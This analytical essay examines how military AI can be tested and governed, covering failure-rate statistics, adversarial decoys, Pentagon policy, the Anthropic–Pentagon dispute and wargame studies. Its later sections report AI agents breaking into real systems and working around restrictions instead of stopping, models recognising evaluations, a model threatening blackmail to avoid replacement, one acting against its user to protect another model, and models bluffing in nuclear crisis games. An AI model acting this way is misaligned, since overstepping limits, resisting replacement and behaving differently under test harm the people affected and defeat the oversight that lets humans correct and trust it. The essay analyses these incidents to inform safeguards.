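Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has compared AI with the sling. He said that whoever threw the first stone from a sling had to be confident that it would hit the intended target (White and Schogol, 2026, *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’*). According to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026), Bradley believes that AI could determine what to hit, but only if people can be confident that it will deliver violence where they intend.

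In Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026), Bradley called for a "reality check" and said that existing trials and validation standards would remain critical. He was asking combat AI to meet the same standard as other weapons, though some readers thought he wanted a harder one. The same standard may still be harder for AI to meet, since a few dozen tests may not show how it will behave, as a few dozen throws would for a slinger's stone. Bradley also warned that no algorithm perfectly models a "black swan", a rare event that nobody predicted.

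### Three hundred clean tests

Suppose a weapon goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. If it really failed 1% of the time, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean about 100 failures in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials aren't enough to show that.

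In general, ruling out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p clean trials, because −ln(0.05) is roughly 3:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 |

A clean run of trials can be misleading if it follows failed attempts. Suppose a weapon fails a trial, its makers install a patch that does nothing, and testing starts again. A weapon with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Over ten attempts, its chance of doing so at least once is about 40%. An official who sees only the last set of trials would be too confident in the weapon.

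*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. It builds on a 1953 estimator that biologists can use to judge how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. If six kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 300 trials, the estimated chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is about 6/300, or 2%. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop.

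Their basic guarantee requires independent test cases drawn from the conditions of actual use, though an extension allows for some differences. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that existing test cases often don't follow the pattern of real operation. For example, thousands of flights without a failure over a desert range can't establish a failure rate for a port in winter.

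Testers can get more evidence from each trial by using decoys designed to expose a bad seeker. Suppose the decoys would fool a bad seeker 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. The good seeker is then nine times as likely to pass a trial. Kaur calculates that getting as much evidence from ordinary trials would take about 4,400 of them if the worse system fails once in 1,000 trials and the better one half as often. This is a strong reply to the complaint that rigorous testing must be slow, although testers need some idea of what might fool the seeker.

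### Shared faults and enemies who learn

The 300-trial calculation holds only if failures are independent, and identical copies of one program can all fail together. Suppose a fleet of drones flies 100 missions a day and fails on 1% of them. If the failures are unrelated, about one mission goes wrong each day. But if the drones fail only in an unusual haze that occurs one day in 100, and every drone fails in it, there are still 100 failures in 10,000 missions over 100 days, but they all happen on the same day, perhaps before anyone can ground the fleet.

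Testing is also much less likely to find the fault. If testers fly their 300 trials over three days, they have this chance of never meeting the haze:

0.99³ ≈ 97%

They have 300 results but only three independent samples of the weather. To rule out a 1% share of bad days with the usual confidence, they would need about 300 days with unrelated weather, or another way to reproduce that variety.

An enemy can do more damage than the weather because an enemy can search for the fault. Suppose one decoy shape in 1,000 fools a seeker. Testers who try 300 shapes at random have a 74% chance of finding none that works. An enemy who finds one in battle can use it every time, raising the failure rate from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

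Low agency makes test results more reliable because a weapon's seeker won't behave strategically to pass. This advantage is limited, though, because the enemy can find ways to make the seeker fail after testing. When the enemy's tactics change, approval based on those results should therefore expire, or the seeker should at least be tested again.

### The tired eighteen-year-old

An imperfect machine may still be better than the person it would replace. In the interview with Schneider, Horowitz compared an autonomous weapon with "the 18-year-old on their fifth cigarette". Horowitz finds the ethical arguments against the weapon unpersuasive if it hits the intended target more reliably and a person remains responsible for using it.

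A machine's error rate should be compared with the human error rate. If soldiers misidentify 3% of targets and a machine misidentifies 1%, refusing to use the machine means two more mistakes in every 100 targets. The human rate should reflect real operators, who get tired and frightened and can misread accurate data, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

But somebody has to measure both error rates on the same task, which can take a lot of testing when people rarely make mistakes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers cause a fatal accident at most about once in 250 million kilometres. Even if it caused no deaths, a self-driving car would need about 750 million kilometres of test driving to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. Soldiers probably misidentify targets far more often than drivers cause fatal accidents, so a shorter trial would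 be enough, but the armed forces would have to test the soldiers as well as the machine.

A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes in total. If soldiers make 100 decisions and get 3% wrong, they make three mistakes, while a machine that makes 1,000 decisions and gets 1% wrong makes ten. The extra decisions may be worth having, for instance if they stop attacks, but the machine's lower error rate doesn't by itself show that they are.

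Shared faults also matter here. Soldiers with the same training can make the same mistake, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, but they still differ in experience and temperament, while a thousand copies of one program may have no such differences.

### The cost of waiting

Hegseth argued that moving slowly is more dangerous than using imperfect AI. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described this danger in a September speech, telling officers to assume that autonomous systems will hunt their troops (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). He said that new Russian recruits survive as little as 20 to 30 minutes in some parts of the front line in Ukraine, and that the advantage will go to whoever decides and acts first.

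Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that Pentagon officials must treat delays in handling requests for counter-drone equipment as operational risks. The directive also aims to remove several bottlenecks, including slow safety reviews. Under a version dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth has also described barriers in test and evaluation of AI as operational risks.

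Counting the harm from delay is sensible, because a base that waits three months for a defence against drones may lose people in those months. Weighing that harm against the benefit of a trial doesn't require knowing whether the system understands anything. Suppose the system would save two lives a month, so that a three-month trial means six more deaths. If there is a 10% chance that the trial would find and prevent a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, the trial saves ten lives on average and is worth the delay. If the chance is 5%, it saves only five on average, so the delay does more harm than good.

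Requiring officials to report every refusal, but not every approval that skipped a useful test, is less sensible because it gives them a reason to approve too much. A fairer record would include both.

Some delays also produce no useful evidence, so the armed forces lose little by removing them. The counter-drone task force is to keep shared hazard assessments and approved safety measures, which could spare each base from repeating the same work. Horowitz complains that many people in the Pentagon held back from developing autonomous weapons because they wrongly believed that Directive 3000.09 prohibits them. Correcting that belief would save time without loosening any rule.

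Frequent software updates make testing harder. The Department of War wants to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which is a reasonable answer to decoys. But an update can introduce new faults, and failure-free trials of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. A force that replaced a model every 30 days would have to run ten trials a day to keep renewing its 1% limit. Replaying recorded data would make this testing easier, provided the recordings were updated as the enemy adapted.

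### Do militaries police themselves?

Horowitz argues that outside pressure for safety may be less necessary than critics think, because "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries." Commanders and operators may die if a weapon fails, which is a good reason to expect militaries to be careful with weapons, whether or not the weapons have goals.

But the incentive depends on what commanders believe, and they can be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes early "hype periods", when people think a technology works better than it does, which may be followed by "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. During a hype period, a commander who wants reliable weapons may buy an unreliable one. The Army, for example, wanted Patriot to work but relied on its automatic mode despite warnings that proved correct.

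Leaders can also reward something other than reliability. Hegseth's January memo makes deployment speed a focus of the monthly reports on its main projects, and doesn't call for failure rates alongside it. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the memo measures success by how fast units adopt AI, which is an overstatement because the memo also calls for measures of "mission impact".

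A military's self-interest protects civilians less than it protects its troops, since a weapon that often hits the wrong car may still help win battles. Self-interest may also be a weak safeguard at headquarters. Horowitz told Schneider that he worries less about drone swarms than about senior leaders trusting dashboards such as Maven too much, because the training and procedures for soldiers in the field don't necessarily apply to those leaders.

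### Putting judgment in beforehand

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that people should build their judgment into a system before a battle and rely less on overriding it during one. He imagines soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. If cues such as how the van is moving or what it is near are regular enough to guide a soldier, Santoro argues, engineers can in principle put them into a model, although many people think only someone on the spot can judge them.

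The system also has to balance the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing innocent people. Santoro thinks commanders should settle this in advance through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it doesn't depend on a frightened soldier. For example, they might decide that attacking a harmless van is four times as bad as letting a hostile one through. The system should then attack only if the probability that the van is hostile is above

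4 / (4 + 1) = 80%.

That is an advantage over leaving each soldier to guess, but the threshold is useful only if the system's probabilities are right. Suppose its developers set it up in a district where one suspicious van in five was hostile, and the unit moves to one where only one in fifty is. Evidence that used to justify a probability of 80% now justifies only about 25%. If the software keeps reporting 80%, most of the vans it attacks at that reading will be harmless.

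Santoro anticipates the objection that battles are too varied for any model, and asks why a tired operator should do better in a situation nobody has seen before. The operator often won't, but a person can recognise that a scene is strange and wait for another look, which a system can do only if it reliably detects unfamiliar inputs.

Under this proposal, operators would watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong instead of reviewing each decision. This kind of monitoring suits a system whose errors build up slowly enough to show a pattern. It is less useful against a single catastrophic mistake, because the pattern would appear only after the first school or hospital had been hit. Santoro would therefore relax the requirement that operators approve each strike, but set much stricter requirements for design and testing.

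### What should decide how strict the rules are?

For a system without goals, safeguards exist to reduce the harm from mistakes. The expected harm is roughly

number of uses × failure rate × harm from each failure before someone stops or reverses it.

The harm from a failure depends on how severe it is, how much damage the system can do before anyone intervenes, and whether people can undo the mistake afterwards. Faster systems can do more damage in that time. Wider use adds more occasions for failure and lets a shared fault cause harm in many places at once. When tests closely match real use, people have more reason to trust the measured failure rate. The total harm then has to be weighed against the harm the system prevents.

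Agency doesn't appear in the formula as a separate term. Low agency helps by making test results better evidence about the failure rate, so it supports lighter rules most where the tests closely match real use. The factors look quite different for three systems:

| | Ship's defensive gun | Loitering munition over a town | Logistics software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Can kill friendly aircrew or sailors | Can kill civilians | Usually causes waste or delay |
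| Scale | A few guns per ship, with shared software | Possibly hundreds of copies | Thousands of orders |
| Reversibility | None after it fires | None after it strikes | Usually high |
| Speed | Seconds | Minutes of searching, then an instant attack | Hours or days |
| Match between tests and use | Fairly close | Poor | Close in peacetime, weaker in war |

A ship's gun usually faces few objects at a time, and testers can fly realistic targets at it. This fits Horowitz's rule of thumb that autonomy is easier to use on a "cleaner" battlefield. Because the gun has no goals, good trials are strong evidence of how it will behave. The Navy can therefore reasonably skip approval for each burst, provided it has strict trials and rules that keep friendly aircraft clear. Even the Future of Life Institute's *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons*, which defends mandatory human control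 of weapons that target people, would exempt missile defences. Directive 3000.09 also exempts such guns from its senior review.

A loitering munition circles an area until it finds a target. Horowitz describes one that checks each object with an image classifier until it finds a Russian tank, and that nobody can recall. Suppose it has passed 300 trials on civilian vehicles and so might still mistake 1% of them for tanks. If it passes 200 vehicles over a town with no tanks, its chance of attacking one would be

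1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

To bring that chance down to about 1%, the error rate would have to be 1 in 20,000 per vehicle, and establishing that rate would take about 60,000 independent trials without an error. Testers could run that many trials on recorded images, but 60,000 pictures from one town in one week aren't independent. The enemy can also hide tanks among lorries. The machine's lack of goals doesn't fix these problems.

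Such a weapon needs strict limits over a town. An operator could choose the target while the radio link works and let the weapon complete only the last part of the attack alone. Some Ukrainian drones already do this when jamming cuts the link in the final kilometre. A military could also let the weapon search on its own for longer at sea or over an area that civilians have left.

Logistics software comes closest to justifying the claim that low agency always supports lighter rules. If a program sends a brigade the wrong spare parts, clerks can usually send the right ones the next day. Past supply orders provide plenty of realistic test cases, and an army can try the program at one depot before using it everywhere. A trial period and regular spot checks may be enough.

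The same program would need stricter rules if it allocated blood or air-defence missiles during an attack, when there might be no time to correct a misdirected delivery. Peacetime orders would be a poor guide to what units need under fire, and an enemy might feed the program false reports. An army could guard against the resulting errors by giving each unit an emergency stock that the program cannot move.

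## What changes if the system is more like an agent?

A low estimate of machine agency is easiest to defend for a missile's seeker, which does one narrow job. It is harder to defend for a language-model agent, which takes an order in plain English, works out the steps and keeps going until it has a result. An estimate that is right for the seeker could be wrong for the agent, so a single estimate can't cover all military AI.

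The agent and the seeker may also differ in only one sense of agency. Perhaps neither has intentions or understands anything, but people can predict the agent better by treating it as a planner, which doesn't help them predict the seeker. This weaker sense of agency matters more for safety rules, since a commander mainly needs to know what the system will do.

### From a workflow to a plan

Much of what the Pentagon has publicly shown of Maven follows steps that designers laid out in advance. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each. The user picks one, checks which weapons are nearby, and compares them by measures such as time to strike.

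An agent plans its own steps toward a goal. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) describes software that checks its own results and tries again if it hasn't reached the goal. In one hypothetical, a commander says a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which one. Nobody has programmed the software to look for hostages. The agent searches the available feeds, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and gives a probability that the hostage is in a particular truck. It could also send a drone for a closer look without asking anyone.

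These agents also keep a memory of earlier tasks. An agent might raise its threat rating for a quiet area because similar radar readings once came before an ambush. It may therefore give different answers for two scenes that look the same to an officer, who can't easily tell whether the difference comes from relevant information in the agent's memory or from a mistake. Memory also complicates testing, because the agent's behavior may change after a trial as its memory is updated.

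Most of these examples are still hypothetical. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, the Anduril command software used in many of them, runs on a language model. But the Department of War is building something similar. In June 2026 it announced the launch of Agent Network in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", so they can propose something that nobody asked about. The department promises rigorous testing. It also says that Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

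The assurance about selection is narrower than it sounds. If agents reduce 5,000 possible targets to ten options, they have ruled out 4,990 before the commander chooses.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports doubts about whether agents are ready for this. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, it processes, and that it will make something up if a task needs more. The argument is strongest for answers a model gives directly, because an agent can use an ordinary program for hard calculations.

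A Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. The official was enthusiastic about letting people in the department build their own agents. But a review process like the one in Directive 3000.09 starts when somebody submits a system for approval, so it would miss an agent that an analyst built without telling anyone.

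### Who chose the evidence?

Davidovic argues that agents of this kind can't be reconciled with the human judgment that governments say they want. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human judgment is doing its job only if it is part of the explanation of why a strike happened.
2. What mostly explains why a force hit one target and not another is the aim of the operation and the evidence about the targets.
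3. An agent that combines intelligence decides which evidence counts, and turns the commander's aim into smaller goals of its own devising.
4. So the officer who approves the strike at the end explains very little.

Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor. A policeman reports that a suspect was near a murder and owns the type of gun used, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. To find out why, an investigator would look at what the policeman left out, not at who signed the papers. The comparison applies even to a careful officer with plenty of time, whereas complaints about hurried approval do not.

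Davidovic argues that the judgment people exercise when they design and test an agent is too remote once the agent can remake its plan. Supervisors watching the agent at work would have too much to follow without another AI system, which would also have to do some interpreting. Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic and recommends better testing, controls that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgment may be from the result.

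The conclusion seems too strong. Commanders have always depended on staff who decide what to show them, and few people would say that a general's judgment therefore doesn't matter. A person also sets the aim of an operation, and a narrow aim leaves the agent fewer choices. But it does seem right that approving a proposal can't restore evidence the agent left out earlier. One remedy would be for analysts to prepare some target files from the raw data without the agent, then compare them with the agent's. They would learn what it tends to leave out, which they can't learn by studying its proposals.

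All of this would apply even if the agent understood nothing, as long as it sorted evidence in ways its users didn't choose and couldn't follow.

### Agents that don't stop

The best evidence about how agents behave comes from AI companies and government testers, not from armed forces. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude took actions its developers had not intended on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude could not finish a task as given, and it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

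The detailed examples involved ordinary tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms, according to a summary on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for software developers. Anthropic thought clearer statements of what Claude was allowed to do might have prevented some of the failures.

A September assessment by Anthropic covers more serious incidents. In seven runs of cybersecurity exercises, four Claude models broke into real outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the exercises connected. When Anthropic later rebuilt part of the scenario as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

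Anthropic called the behaviour reckless. It also found that the models pursued only the exercise they had been given, didn't coordinate with other agents and didn't try to evade oversight. Its staff searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and few of those can have combined an impossible task with an open route to real systems. The simulation results are a better guide than the transcript search to how an agent would behave in that position.

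Armies want persistence from a lieutenant under mission command, but a lieutenant can usually tell an obstacle from a prohibition. The persistence that makes an AI agent useful would also make it dangerous if it treated a rule about protected sites as another obstacle to overcome.

Clear limits do help. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that it was unauthorised. Those clues weren't enough to stop Mythos 5, which gave up only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

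### Tests that a model may recognise

Passing a test is weaker evidence about a system that can tell it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports one of the institute's tests, in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose, as the worst case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects one 96% of the time, then 300 clean trials contain only about 12 that show how it behaves otherwise. Twelve clean trials rule out a failure rate above about 22% with the usual confidence:

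1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

For a seeker that can't recognise a test, the same 300 trials would rule out anything above about 1%.

The worst case may be far from the truth, because a model can suspect a test and behave as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own figures. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, a review of the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to some concrete choice. But the company gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour, or even whether they made it better or worse.

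XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they are more aware of being tested.

Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in the institute's own testing. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A failed test should therefore get nearly full weight, even though a passed one may need to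 be given less.

Testers can reduce the discount by making tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a test set-up that none of the models tried could reliably distinguish from real use. An army might do something similar by replaying records of real operations, though it would have to check whether each new model could tell the difference.

### Patterns or purposes?

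A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and still deny that the models have goals. On this reading, a language model has learned in training which actions tend to follow which situations, and it repeats those patterns. Training rewards finished tasks, so the model keeps taking actions that tend to finish them. The sceptic would class this behaviour as specification gaming by a system with more tools available.

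Anthropic's own research gives the sceptic some support. In earlier tests, Claude threatened to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced this mainly to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on survival, and that the company says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If a model can pick up a behaviour from stories and lose it through more training, there seems little need to suppose that the model wanted to survive.

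That explanation fits the website cases well, since Claude was pursuing tasks that people had given it. But the origin of a disposition doesn't show whether it is a goal, and people get many of their aims from stories too. In simulations from the summer of 2026, Anthropic found cases in which a model acted against its user's instructions for a motive of its own, such as protecting another model. The researchers were looking for such cases, so the findings don't show how common the behaviour is.

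Most safeguards are the same whether or not the system is more like an agent, because they work against unwanted behavior whether it comes from a plan or from blind habit. The system should have access only to what its task requires, and people should be able to see what it did and stop it. Its orders should spell out what it may not do.

The readings differ more over how much a good record should count. If the behaviour is a learned pattern, engineers can try to train it out, test the result in realistic conditions, and relax some restrictions for work that resembles those tests. If the system is pursuing something, good behaviour in minor tasks is weaker evidence of what it will do with more power, so restrictions should stay in place longer. The armed forces would also need to check its work independently rather than rely only on its own reports.

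Even a committed sceptic about machine agency has to worry that a model could detect when it is being tested and behave differently. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to do this in emissions tests, and training could produce the same behaviour in a model without anyone intending it.

### Simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran games in which copies of the same language model controlled eight imaginary countries. Each game lasted 14 turns and began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. On each turn, the models chose from actions ranging from talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some built up arms even from a peaceful start. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons. The models are now obsolete, and one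 had never received the usual safety training, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, taking 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then chose its action. Because the action could differ from the announcement, a model could bluff. Accidents built into the game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

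At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that ranged from a small concession to surrender. They also signaled actions that they didn't intend to take.

GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game with no fixed end, but it became far more aggressive in games with a deadline and won 75% of them. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have judged it safe, perhaps even too passive. Both kinds of game were simulations, so the change in conditions could mislead a tester even if the model didn't recognise that it was being tested.

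The 95% figure comes from only 21 games between three models. The crises were written to be severe and no real people could die, so the figure doesn't estimate how often AI would start a nuclear war. Payne also had no human players in the same games, so the study can't show that people would have done better. The models may have been reproducing the large amount of Cold War strategy in their training data, but a planning assistant that reproduced Cold War brinkmanship would still give a commander aggressive options.

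*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an exercise at the US Army War College on 1 July 2025 in which trainee strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They used Donovan, a system built on GPT-4o, and settled on a policy far less aggressive than its first recommendation. Taiwan did not come up in the students' work or the system's output, though the lead facilitator thought it should have.

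In another exercise 17 days later, a team asked Donovan for a plan early on. About half an hour into the game, the players realised the plan needed resources they didn't have. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call this evidence anecdotal. They also argue that such models can't reason about situations without precedent, but the Taiwan example can't establish that, because the students missed it too. Their advice to think a problem through before consulting the software is still sensible, because it gives a staff something to compare with the machine's plan, whether that plan comes from a habit or a purpose.

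### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, its public argument was about reliability, not about machines having wills of their own. In a statement on 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. He also offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

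Amodei's second reason is close to the rival inference. He argued that without proper oversight, such weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained troops do. Both objections could stop applying if the technology and the safeguards improved. But his objection to mass surveillance of Americans concerned civil liberties, and a more accurate system could make that problem worse.

The government objected to a supplier having a say over military operations. In its March court filings, it argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a war if Anthropic thought the military was crossing the company's limits. Anthropic replied that it couldn't do this once Claude was running on the military's secure systems, and that it couldn't push an update there without the government's help.

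Customers can quickly lose a model that a company runs for them. In June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the government banned foreigners from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. The government caused that shutdown itself, but the example still supports the general worry about dependence. One possible remedy is for the armed forces to run their own copy and decide when to update it.

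In the same month, Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth had rejected Anthropic's petition to change its designation as a supply-chain risk. Courts have since ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one of them unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

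Neither side needs to claim that Claude has intentions. A weapon can be unreliable without having any, and a government might have the same worry about any company that can alter a missile's software.

One version of the government's case needs agency in the thin sense. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in March that Anthropic's policy preferences were built into the model through its "constitution", the document that sets out how Claude should behave. If so, a model could come with a tendency to resist certain orders, and the commander might not be able to remove it. That concern is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a tool under its user's full control. An "any lawful use" clause wouldn't solve the problem either, because it binds the company and doesn't change how the model responds to an order.

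### The cost of each mistake

Officials have to choose safeguards before anyone settles how much agency a system has, and they can be wrong in either direction:

| | The system has little agency | The system has a lot of agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials assume little** | Ordinary tests and limits fit the system, though it can still make deadly mistakes | *Underestimate:* officials trust clean tests too much and give the system access that it uses in ways nobody wanted |
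| **Officials assume a lot** | *Overestimate:* the force pays for safeguards it doesn't need, and staff may credit the system with judgment it lacks or blame it for their own errors | Restrictions cost time and money but reduce a real danger |

The worst result of an underestimate is probably more serious, since it may not appear until the agent has access to something important. That doesn't justify every precaution. Suppose that isolating an agent and having a separate team check its work costs $1 million, and would prevent $50 million of damage if the agent pursued its task past its limits. The precaution pays for itself if the chance of that is above 2% (1 / 50). Results like those from the September simulation put the chance well above 2% for some agents in some conditions. For a missile's seeker the chance is close to zero, so disguising tests from it would waste money.

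Overestimating a system's agency can also lead to deaths. An officer who thinks of an agent as a colleague may stop checking whether targets make sense, expecting the agent to notice when one doesn't. The War College player who defended a bad plan made a mistake of this kind. Even an official who takes agents very seriously as a threat could make it, because a system can be persistent enough to get around a rule without understanding why the rule exists.
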